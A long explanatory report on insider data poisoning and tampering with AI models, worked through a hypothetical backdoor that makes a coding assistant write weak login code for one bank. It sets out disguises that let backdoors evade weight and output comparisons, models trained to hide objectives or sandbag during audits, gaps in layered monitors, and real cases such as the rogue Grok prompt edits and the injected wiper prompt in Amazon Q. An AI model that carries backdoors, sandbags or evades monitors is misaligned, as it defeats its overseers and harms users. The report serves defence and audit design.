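Fernhill knows which model it started from, so its testers can look for what the update changed. If they give both versions the same prompts and compare the answers, they will see the hidden behaviour only if a prompt contains the trigger. Newer methods compare the models' weights, their internal activity or the probability they give to each possible next word, and turn the differences into a ranked list of words. If an update has secretly taught a model to talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

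In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several of these methods on five backdoors in a 4-billion-weight model. One backdoor made the model talk about whales. The table shows how high the first whale-related word ranked when they used their best method to compare the models' weights, and when they compared next-word probabilities on ordinary text.

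| Version of the whale backdoor | Rank when comparing weights | Rank when comparing probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 1 | 1 |
| Trained to act normally on ordinary prompts | 1 | 8,582 |
| Weights rearranged without changing the model's behaviour | 101 | 1 |
| Training limited to certain parts of the network | 261 | 1 |

Each method failed against disguises that did not affect the other, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both. An attacker who controlled the whole training process could try to combine the disguises. Ruth controls only some of the data, so she cannot rearrange the weights or choose which parts of the network to train. Fernhill's limits on her access also reduce the number of disguises its testers have to defeat.

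The rankings make these methods look more useful than they would be in practice, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew to look for whales. A real tester would have to pick out the suspicious word without that knowledge, and even the best list also contained "the", "for" and "who".

Ruth's flaw would be harder to spot because no single word sums up weak login code, but the bank's name might stand out. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried a method that looks for the trigger, and it ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors. But it also ranked those words high in harmless models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. If Ruth says her batch contains more login code for banking customers, finding the bank's name would not prove tampering, because an honest batch could make it stand out too.

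*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another way to look for triggers. The method often identifies part of the trigger from the weights alone, ranking it first among tens of thousands of tokens, so testers do not have to run software they do not trust. But an attacker who knows the method can use training to suppress the signal it relies on without weakening the backdoor.

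The methods that compare two versions need a clean version to start from, and Hughes and colleagues argue that auditors often lack one. Fernhill has one for now. But if it misses Ruth's examples and leaves them in the dataset, its next update will probably contain the same backdoor, and comparing it with the version before will show no change. Fernhill should therefore also keep a model from before Ruth's batch and compare each new version with that.

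### Looking inside the model

A white-box audit examines a model's weights or internal activity. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, describes a 2025 Anthropic exercise that tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective. Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three had access to the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only question the model. The result supports giving auditors more access, but it does not show how much of the success came from looking inside the model, because the training data also contained clues.

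In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to an AI investigator with chat, data-analysis and white-box tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

White-box tools gave mixed results in the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. For models with the stronger kind, they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

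Some gains were much larger than the average. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into features that a person may be able to recognise. With it, the investigator found one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without it. Several other tools did even better on that model, including two that used only its outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an investigator could misread good evidence. For example, when a model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, the investigator saw this in the summaries but mistook it for flattery.

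Fernhill learns nothing from an audit about a model that someone substitutes afterwards. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a best case in which companies prevent such swaps, audit the finished model and keep a tamper-proof record of all its training data for auditors to search. The paper, an informal research note rather than a survey of companies, also reports a suspicion that leading AI companies were running audits but not reliably preventing swaps. If that is right, a company could learn more by first making sure it serves the model it tested than by buying a better audit.

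### Trying the update on a few users

Developers often release an update to a small share of users first. This can reveal faults that depend on real projects or on the machines that serve the model. Whether it could reveal a backdoor depends partly on how the developer chooses those users.

Suppose Fernhill releases the update to a random 1% of its business customers. The bank has a 1% chance of being included. If Fernhill instead picks a random 1% of individual programmers, and the bank has 200 programmers, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them gets the update. The second trial is much more likely to include Ruth's target, even if both trials involve the same number of people.

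Someone still has to notice the flaw. Weak login code still works, so the bank's programmers may have no reason to complain. Fernhill could run its security scanner on their code, with their permission, but the scanner would probably miss any flaw that it missed during testing.

Fernhill could also look for inputs that the model processes unusually. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that several methods could reliably tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones when the trigger was simple and the model had learned it well. Methods that read internal activity had more difficulty with a complex trigger that depended on information about the user. Ruth's trigger depends on whom the code is for, so it may be closer to the harder case. Developers can keep using such methods to monitor the model after its full release.

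### When the tests disagree

Different tests sometimes conflict, so a developer needs a rule for deciding what to do when that happens. OpenAI faced this problem before releasing its GPT-4o update in April 2025. By its account, the automated evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, and it decided to launch. This change was authorised, but a tampered model could produce the same mix of results.

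The good results were weak evidence against the testers' concerns. The automated evaluations did not measure what was wrong. The trial measured whether users liked the model, as did the new thumbs-up signal used in training, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in it. OpenAI later said it would be willing to block a launch because of testers' impressions even when the metrics looked good.

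In August and September 2025, users complained about Anthropic's Claude models, but the company's evaluations did not show the problem. In its September postmortem, Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that serve the models. One initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

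Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different machines, which made users' reports look inconsistent. Staff did not immediately connect a rise in complaints with the traffic change. Anthropic had authorised the changes that caused or exposed the bugs, so this was not tampering either.

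Passing a test should offset a warning only to the extent that the test could have detected the problem. Suppose one in 1,000 of Fernhill's updates is bad. An experienced tester has doubts about 30% of bad updates and 3% of good ones, so when she doubts an update, the probability that it is bad rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The update then passes three automated tests, each of which catches 10% of bad updates and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If the tests are independent, the three passes lower the probability only to about 0.75%. The update is still more than seven times as likely to be bad as an average one, even though three of the four checks favour release.

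Treating every warning as proof would also be a mistake. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which one team prepared five models for another to examine. Two were sandbagging, meaning they performed worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were harmless, but the first team could give them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the examiners.

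The second team had 160 hours of staff time and classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were sandbagging. The team had relied too heavily on the models' answers, where the odd habits looked suspicious. It also used probes, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. These correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models but produced false alarms, so the team did not know how much to trust them.

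In a second round, the team could train the models before testing them again. Training on a single correct example from a test restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that test, which helped the team find the model it had missed. However, training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The contest involved too few models to give general error rates, but it shows that a team with several kinds of evidence can still do worse than chance.

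Fernhill could respond to a warning by holding the update and testing for the specific concern. For example, if a tester is uneasy about the login code, comparing that code across customers might settle the matter, while a better score on general programming tasks would not. Fernhill should decide in advance who can hold a release, what evidence is enough to clear a warning and who decides if the evidence is mixed. Otherwise, managers eager to release could choose whichever test supports them. If Fernhill releases the update, it should keep the warning on record so that staff can connect it to any later complaints.

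## What do monitoring and red-team exercises find that the other safeguards miss?

If Ruth's 300 examples get past Daniel, the data filter and the tests, the bank will start to receive flawed login code. Fernhill can still detect the scheme by monitoring its staff, its systems and the released model. It can also have a red team try a similar scheme before a real attacker does.

Monitoring can catch backdoors that testing misses because customers supply the trigger in normal use, whereas testers have to guess it. Suppose that 2% of the login programs Fernhill's assistant writes contain a serious flaw by accident, and that Ruth's examples raise this to 30% for the bank. With its customers' permission, Fernhill scans 20 programs from each of them and investigates any customer with three or more flawed ones. This check has a 96% chance of flagging the bank. It will also wrongly flag about 0.7%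 of the others, or 14 customers out of 2,000, few enough to check by hand. But about six of the bank's 20 programs will already be flawed by then, and if the scanner can't detect Ruth's flaw, Fernhill could scan for years without noticing it.

### Logs and alerts

Once Fernhill knows about the flaw, it needs records that the culprit could not have edited. An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If an administrator alters Tuesday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The administrator could recalculate all the later hashes, so the system should send the newest hash to a separate team every few minutes. Anyone with the original Wednesday hash can prove that someone changed Tuesday's entry. The separate team should also get an alert if the hashes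 stop arriving, because an intruder may find it easier to switch off a log than to forge it.

A 2023 exercise by CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, showed several ways logs can fail. CISA's red team secretly broke into a large federal organisation and spent five months inside. The organisation kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, so it would have lost those records from the first two months before anyone looked for them. Its investigators misjudged when the break-in had happened because they trusted file timestamps that the red team had altered. They also recorded network traffic on the compromised machines themselves, where the red team could watch them and could have tampered with the recordings.

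Fernhill might not discover Ruth's examples until a year after she added them, so it should keep its logs for at least as long as it uses the data or any model trained on that data. It should store the logs on machines that its data engineers cannot access.

Logs can also trigger alerts during suspicious activity. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit software security foundation, recommends monitoring for suspicious changes to data, such as edits outside office hours. That might catch an intruder who uses Ruth's account at night, but Ruth herself can add her examples during the working day, a few at a time, and appear to be doing her job.

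Anthropic's 2025 security measures include automated alerts and honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake password file. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so an alert from one is rarely a false alarm. Anthropic also expected its two-party rule for access to weights to make monitoring easier, because fewer people have access at any moment.

Developers increasingly use AI to sort monitoring alerts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers of monitoring for its internal AI agents: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews its behaviour, an agent that investigates and a further automated investigation. People then respond. This arrangement can keep false alarms manageable, but its miss rates do not multiply as those of independent safeguards do. If each layer receives only what the previous one flagged, and the first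 layer misses 30% of bad changes, the whole system misses at least 30%, however good the later layers are.

### Checking the model and the filters again

Fernhill can keep checking the hashes of its weights while the model is in service. OWASP recommends checking system prompts and other settings against their approved versions in the same way.

The frequency and timing of these checks determine how long a swapped model can stay in service. If Fernhill checks every hour on the hour, a swap made at a random moment will last half an hour on average. With a monthly check, it would last about two weeks. An intruder who knows the schedule can avoid every check by installing the corrupted model at five past the hour and restoring the original at five to. Random timing prevents this. If the checks come at random, once an hour on average, a ten-minute swap has a 15% chance of coinciding with one.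 An intruder who makes 30 such swaps has a 99% chance of coinciding with at least one check.

Planting known-bad examples, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest, can do the same job for the data filter. If an intact filter misses 5% of such examples and a sabotaged one misses half, Fernhill could plant 20 and investigate whenever the filter misses four or more. This would catch a sabotaged filter 99.9% of the time and raise a false alarm on an intact one 1.6% of the time.

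This works only if the planted examples resemble the attack. If a friend of Ruth's disables only the rule about weak login code, the filter will still catch 20 planted examples of other kinds, and the test won't reveal the change. The examples also need to change regularly and stay secret from the people who maintain the filter. The federal organisation that CISA tested was used to catching the particular techniques of its internal red teams, and a new team using different techniques evaded nearly all of its detection rules.

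Planted events can test alerts as well. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a later exercise at a US critical infrastructure organisation, in which the red team staged 13 events to provoke a response. In one, the team created new accounts and gave them the highest administrator rights. Nobody noticed, because the alert for that event was switched off, although a list of the organisation's safeguards would have included it. The organisation switched the alert on, the team repeated the event and the alert appeared.

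### Making secret changes public

Fernhill's own logs are of little use to the bank because it has to trust Fernhill to keep them honestly and to read them. A public transparency log lets outsiders such as the bank check the entries for themselves.

The best-established example is Certificate Transparency, which protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement from a company called a certificate authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. Browsers trust many authorities, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any site, so a careless or corrupt authority can help someone impersonate the bank without the bank knowing. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public append-only logs, and the main browsers reject most certificates without proof of logging. An authority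 can still issue a bad certificate, but it can hardly hide one that these browsers will accept.

These logs arrange their hashes in a tree. The log hashes each certificate, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until a single hash remains at the top. Changing any certificate changes the top hash. The operator can prove that one certificate is in a log of a million by supplying only about 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree, and a similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's. A dishonest operator might still show one version of the log to the bank and another to everyone else, so people who watch the logs need to compare the top hashes they receive.

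They also have to check what the log contains. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission between February 2024 and August 2025 for an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public service that helps computers find websites. Cloudflare learned of the certificates from outsiders. Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) described them on a public mailing list on 3 September 2025, when three were still valid.

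The log allowed an outsider with no special access to find the certificates and prove that they existed, but this took about a year and a half. Red Hot Cyber reported that Cloudflare had not been checking the logs regularly and acknowledged partial responsibility. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this and had to assume that someone might still hold them. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

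Apple applies the same idea to AI in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple publishes the hash of each version of the servers' software in a public append-only log. Before a user's device sends a request, the server's hardware has to prove which software it is running, and the device sends nothing if that version is not in the log. Apple also releases the software for outside researchers to inspect. An employee trying to run altered software on these servers would have to publish its hash or bypass the hardware's check.

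Fernhill could publish a log entry for every combination of weights, system prompt and filters it puts into service. The bank's software would then refuse to use a model missing from the log. This would be most useful against a targeted swap, in which somebody gives one customer a different model from everyone else. Fernhill's staff could also compare the public entries with their approval records, and an entry without an approval would mean someone had made an unauthorised change.

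Like a signature, the log would not stop Ruth, because Fernhill would publish the hash of its poisoned model without knowing it was poisoned. A hash also shows that a model has changed but not how, and outsiders cannot inspect weights that the company keeps secret.

### What a published system prompt proves

A system prompt is short and readable, so a developer can publish the whole text instead of a hash. Anthropic and xAI have published system prompts for their chatbots. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders notice a strange instruction and makes it harder for the company to deny later what it said the prompt was. An employee who sees the real prompt can also compare it with the published one.

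Publishing a chatbot's prompt does not prove that the servers are using it. Somebody with access could change the live prompt and leave the public copy alone. The company might also add other instructions for some users, or change the prompt several times between publications. Asking the chatbot to repeat its prompt provides only weak evidence, because it might refuse, leave something out or invent plausible text.

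If the developer sells direct access to the same model, outsiders could try the published prompt there and compare the answers with the chatbot's. A large and consistent difference would suggest something else has changed, although it might be the filters, the settings or the model version. A few similar answers would prove little, since a hostile instruction might apply to only one topic.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that security standards cover attestation of both the model and the system prompt. This would prove to users that they are getting the model the company claims and that the live prompt matches the published one. It wouldn't show that the prompt is harmless, because an innocent-looking phrase in it might trigger a backdoor.

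### Limiting the damage

Most monitoring reduces how long a bad change stays in place but does not prevent it. The damage depends on how quickly Fernhill notices the change and responds, and on whether the harm stops when the company restores the old model. A chatbot stops insulting people once the old version is back, but code written by a bad model can remain in use. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a developer discovering after nine months that its coding model was compromised. By then, companies across the economy have used the model's code and can no longer tell which of it is safe. Fernhill could restore its old model quickly, but it would also have to tell the bank which programs to check, so it needs a record of which version of the model wrote what.

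Monitoring can prevent harm if it holds back an answer or an action until a check is complete. Researchers call this approach AI control. They assume that a model may be compromised and look for ways to use it safely anyway, for example by watching its outputs, isolating it or giving it only narrow tasks. Fernhill could scan login code before the customer sees it, but the scan would have to be fast. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in its defences against misuse, where slower monitors performed better than real-time ones but could not intervene immediately.

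The monitor should also have a different training history from the model it watches. If Fernhill fine-tuned both on the dataset that contains Ruth's examples, the monitor might learn to treat the weak login code as normal. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work, so that one compromised developer would not affect every model.

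### Attacking the whole combination

Fernhill could test its safeguards one at a time by sending Daniel doctored batches, running known attacks through the filter and giving its testers a model with a backdoor. These tests are fairly cheap and Fernhill can repeat them often, but they miss problems in how the safeguards work together. The filter might flag a batch but send the alert to a mailbox that nobody reads, or the servers might accept a model that never went through testing.

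To look for these problems, Fernhill could recruit an engineer called Maya and give her the same role, laptop and permissions as Ruth. Maya's goal is to get a harmless, marked change into production. She might write 300 examples that teach the assistant to name a variable "bluelantern" whenever the project belongs to a company she has invented. No real customer is likely to trigger the behaviour, but the organisers can easily check whether the model has learned it. They keep the hashes of her examples so they can remove them later. Removing the examples will not remove the behaviour from a model already trained on them, so the organisers may prefer to stop the exercise just before release.

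If Daniel rejects Maya's batch, the organisers can record his decision and then let a copy continue through an isolated test system to see what the later safeguards would have done. Suppose that in 20 exercises, each with one batch, Daniel misses eight batches and the filter misses eight. If they failed independently, they would both miss about 16% of batches (0.4 × 0.4). But if six of the batches Daniel misses are also missed by the filter, they both miss 30%, because the filter catches only two of the eight that get past Daniel.

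A filter that looks for insecure code is not designed to flag a harmless change such as an odd variable name, so the exercise tests Fernhill's approvals and records better than its ability to recognise harm. Fernhill could test both by using harmless changes in its real systems and dangerous ones in an isolated copy.

### Two break-ins by invitation

In 2023, a CISA red team secretly entered the network of a large civilian organisation in the US federal government. CISA's July 2024 report on the exercise has a title ending in "Highlights the Necessity of Defense-in-Depth". The team began with no inside access. It got into one part of the network through a web server that the organisation had left unpatched for three months, and took that part over completely. It lacked the passwords to get from there into the main Windows network, so it tricked an employee into running a malicious file.

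Inside the Windows network, the team found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Two of the accounts had powerful administrator rights and passwords more than eight years old. The team eventually controlled the whole network and used it to reach a machine at a partner organisation. After five months, the target organisation's security staff did not appear to be investigating, and the red team told them about the intrusion.

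Several safeguards partly worked. Security software quarantined some of the team's tools, including the first malicious file, but staff did not always read its alerts. An identity management system blocked some common ways of misusing credentials, so the team used accounts that the organisation had never enrolled in it. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd network behaviour without the security staff knowing, and the team avoided them by reinstalling its software elsewhere. A bug made one of the team's tools send 8 gigabytes of data in an afternoon, and the monitoring tools did not flag this as unusual.

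CISA concluded that organisations need several varied layers of protection. Another possible reading is that this organisation already had layers but did not maintain or connect them. A new detection tool would have added little if its alerts had gone to the people who were not reading the existing ones.

CISA's second report, from November 2024, describes an exercise of about three months that a critical infrastructure organisation had requested. The red team sent deceptive emails to 13 employees. One employee ran two malicious files, but a technical control the team had not known about stopped both. The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing systems and found a web shell, a hidden program for controlling a server, left behind after an earlier security test. Within about two weeks of getting in, the team controlled a central Windows server that gave it access to nearly every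 Windows machine in the organisation. The team reached several sensitive business systems but found no way to the private network that held the industrial equipment.

These defenders did better. They noticed someone using a powerful key at unusual times and for unusual durations, and over several weeks they removed the red team from all but four machines. The organisers eventually asked them to stop blocking the team so that the exercise could continue. However, the defenders started looking only after CISA had reported the vulnerability to them, so the exercise does not show whether they would have noticed the intrusion without being told. They also detected little of what the team did on their Windows systems.

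CISA's teams attacked ordinary networks, and neither tried to alter an AI model. Two exercises can't establish how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere, but they show that outsiders can sometimes get an insider's access. Maya's exercise starts with that access. Outsiders have also started to test monitoring at AI companies. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents as of July 2026. OpenAI has since extended its coverage.

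### A proposal for poisoning exercises

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises aimed specifically at tampering. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team attacked military networks using only publicly available tools. The team's success exposed serious weaknesses and contributed to the creation of what became US Cyber Command.

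The proposal divides the work between intelligence agencies and private security firms because few teams are skilled at both breaking into networks and corrupting models. The agencies' teams would try to reach an AI company's training data, computing clusters and development systems. The firms would start with various levels of access and try to sabotage the model or give it a hidden behaviour. In early rounds, the firms would have full access, plenty of time and knowledge of the defences. Later rounds would remove these advantages one by one to find the weakest set of defences with which the company can still detect and block the attack.

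Dividing the attack between two teams makes the exercises easier to staff but does not test how the two stages connect. An alert during the break-in might lead the company to check its dataset before the poison takes effect, or might never reach the people who run training. To estimate the chance that a complete attack succeeds, the government would need to know how often poisoning works after the kind of break-in the first team achieved. If the second team starts with better access than that, multiplying the two success rates will overestimate that chance.

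Banerjee and Aarne recommend attacking a copy of the training system, because attacking the real one could ruin a training run worth millions of dollars. They are not confident that a copy would be realistic enough. They are also unsure how to test attacks that poison pre-training data, because later training might remove the effect. The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in its second year. Detailed results would be classified, but all participants would get anonymised lessons.

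### What twenty clean exercises show

Suppose Fernhill runs 20 exercises like Maya's and none succeeds. The true success rate need not be zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139, or about 14%

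An attacker might therefore succeed up to one time in seven even though the red team never did. For larger numbers of exercises, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of exercises.

| Exercises, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The earlier calculation gave Fernhill's three safeguards a joint miss rate of 0.6%, assuming they were independent. To confirm a rate that low through exercises alone, Fernhill would need to run about 500 without a single unauthorised change getting through, and no company is likely to run that many. Testing the safeguards one at a time yields far more data, but calculating a joint rate from those results requires an assumption about how independent the safeguards are. Whole-path exercises can help check that assumption,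 since even 20 of them could reveal that two safeguards keep missing the same changes.

The calculation also assumes that the 20 exercises are independent attempts drawn from the attacks that Fernhill fears. If Maya tries the same trick 20 times, Fernhill learns little about other attacks. The results also go out of date, because a new filter or a reorganised approval team may behave differently from the old one.

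A successful red-team attempt is easier to interpret than a failed one. If Maya gets her change into production once, Fernhill knows that a path exists and can trace it in the logs.

### Scope, warning and repairs

Every exercise has rules that a real attacker can ignore. Maya will not bribe Daniel or threaten his family, and Fernhill's lawyers may forbid her from touching its data vendors or cloud provider. CISA notes that organisations rarely test the connections between their own networks and their partners', because of questions about ownership and legal agreements, and because suppliers share little information. Fernhill should list what it excluded next to the results, so that nobody takes 20 clean exercises as evidence about untested paths.

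An exercise's goal also limits what it can find. Anthropic's 2025 account describes outside testers who look for weaknesses in the protection of its model weights, under a standard aimed at theft. A team that fails to copy the weights might still be able to change a few training examples.

Advance warning can make the safeguards look better than they are. If Daniel knows that an exercise is due this week, he will probably read every batch more carefully, and the exercise will test him at his best. CISA gave its first organisation's security staff no notice, and told only a few trusted contacts. But staff who know about secret exercises may dismiss a real attack as another test. Fernhill could ask employees to report anything suspicious as if it were real, and confirm that it was an exercise only after they have reported it. Attacks and exercises can overlap. During CISA's 2023 exercise, an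 unknown third party exploited the same flaw in the organisation's web server.

An exercise improves security only if somebody fixes what it finds. CISA's first team promptly told its contacts about the unpatched server, but the organisation took more than two weeks to install the patch and did not investigate the affected machines thoroughly. The organisation later removed over 30% of its service accounts and rebuilt groups of servers from scratch.

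At the second organisation, the security team had already warned management about the outdated software that let CISA in, and management had accepted the risk. The security team then invited outside researchers to look for flaws, and one of them broke in through that software. This persuaded management to pay for a firewall, but the security team set it to record attacks, not block them. The web shell that CISA's team found was probably left over from the outside researchers' testing. Fernhill should give each finding an owner and a deadline, and have Maya retry the same path after the repair. It should also check that her 300 examples are no longer in the dataset.

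## Where have combined safeguards failed, and where have they held?

The organisers of Maya's exercise know what she changed and when, but investigators of a real incident have to work this out from the records that survive. The public usually learns only what the company publishes. Some cases are still documented well enough to show what safeguards existed, how a change got past them and who noticed.

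### Three bad changes to Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to public posts on the social network X. Three changes made it misbehave between February and July 2025. Only xAI has given an inside account of what caused each incident.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should".

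Users could read xAI's prompt, so the new line did not stay hidden for long. This was the only safeguard known to have worked, and it worked only after release. It also helped that the line named two of the most famous people in the world, since readers might have overlooked a vaguer instruction. If one employee could deploy the line without asking anyone, xAI either had no rule requiring a second approver or did not enforce it.

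At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, and users noticed almost at once. The next day, xAI said in a statement printed by VentureBeat that the change was unauthorised and that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt edits. It did not say who had done this or how. The person might have exploited a fault in the review software, held an account with too many permissions or misused an emergency override, and each would need a different fix. Grok's replies attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

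The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. It also promised to set up a team to respond around the clock to bad answers that automated systems missed.

The next failure came less than two months later. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed the public instructions to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler. xAI blamed an update that had brought old code back into use. The company said this code made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The code was separate from the language model and was live for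 16 hours, according to the company statement in LatestLY's *Grok explains why it stopped replying to users on July 8* (2025).

xAI did not call the July update unauthorised, so the episode does not test its promise to stop employees from avoiding review. It is a better test of the other two promises. Anyone could read the new line about political incorrectness, but reading it would not have shown how Grok would behave once the old code was also running. As for the response team, 16 hours is a long time for a chatbot to post extremist material in public. The team may have been slow to notice, or it may have noticed and lacked the authority to switch Grok off. xAI eventually froze the account on the Tuesday evening, though Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that people could still use the chatbot privately.

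### Sabotage during training

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 for interfering with other people's training runs. It then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company said he had tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, and that its official projects were unaffected.

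A court ordered Tian Keyu, a former ByteDance intern, to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's larger claim and its demand for a public apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

Tian admits interfering but disputes the scale. In a podcast that month, he said he had stopped or stalled one other intern's programs about five times in ten days because that intern had been shutting down other people's work. Several former colleagues responded with a much more serious account. Five of them put their names to it, according to 虎嗅's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026). Their claims remain allegations, but the colleagues describe in unusual detail how someone could damage a training run and avoid suspicion.

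The colleagues say the sabotage lasted from March to the end of July 2024. Its first target was LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used an existing language model to process text. Someone had added random noise to that model's weights in a shared folder. LlamaGen's training kept failing until its author downloaded a fresh copy of the model, as 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) recounts.

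From April, the target was Goku, a larger video-generation project. The colleagues say they later found code that made training increase the model's errors instead of reducing them. Other code doubled the size of each training step while the logs showed normal values. A third change shuffled the training data differently on every run, so engineers could not reproduce a fault. Scripts also used administrator rights to replace files in PyTorch, a standard software library for training, then restored their original dates and permissions.

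Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle looked for the cause. On 30 July one of them happened to notice altered PyTorch code on a machine with a failing job. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it, and the next day the team found suspicious code in Tian's personal directory. According to the colleagues, he had been attending the meetings where they tried to explain the faults.

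If this account is accurate, ByteDance had a useful record from the start but did not know which machine to look up in it. The training logs were less useful because the altered software produced them. Checking the shared weights and PyTorch files against hashes of the originals would have exposed both changes within minutes. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to notice sabotage fairly easily, and these engineers noticed that something was wrong, but they took months to realise that someone was causing it.

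Even Tian's own version describes a gap in access control, since he could stop another intern's job without anyone's agreement.

A criminal case in Beijing involved cruder damage. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that a company moved one department's files to a new computing cluster and told its staff they no longer had permission to use the old one. All of them, including an engineer named Wang, replied that they had received the message, but Wang's old password still worked. In September 2024 he logged in to the old cluster, opened another department's folder and entered a command to delete everything in it.

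The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff noticed a problem, traced it to his computer and stopped it. It affected about 89 terabytes of data, including models the company had developed and their training data. Wang received a prison sentence of five years and ten months, and a court dismissed his appeal in June 2026. The company had withdrawn his permission in a message but had not disabled the account, which would have taken an administrator a few minutes.

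### Instructions hidden in coding tools

In July 2025 an outsider altered a code editor extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, adding instructions that told the assistant to wipe users' data. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) relays the account of a person who claimed responsibility, and who said they proposed a change to the extension's public code on 13 July and somehow received administrator credentials. The instructions went out in the official release of 17 July. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but this figure does not show how many installed the bad version.

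Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives its account in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). Its automated build system held an access token, a kind of password for software, with more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add the malicious code, and the next release automatically included it. The code reached customers but could not run because of a syntax error.

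Amazon learned of the problem from security researchers, who reported it on 23 July, six days after the release, and the company published a clean version the next day, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025). Any of several safeguards could have prevented the release. A token with narrower permissions could not have been used to change the code, and a person comparing the release with the previous one might have seen a paragraph in plain English about deleting files. The attacker's mistake protected the customers, but developers cannot count on attackers making mistakes.

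In its response, AWS published the hash of the bad version so customers could check whether they had it. Hashes can identify files that everyone should remove, as well as prove that a file is genuine.

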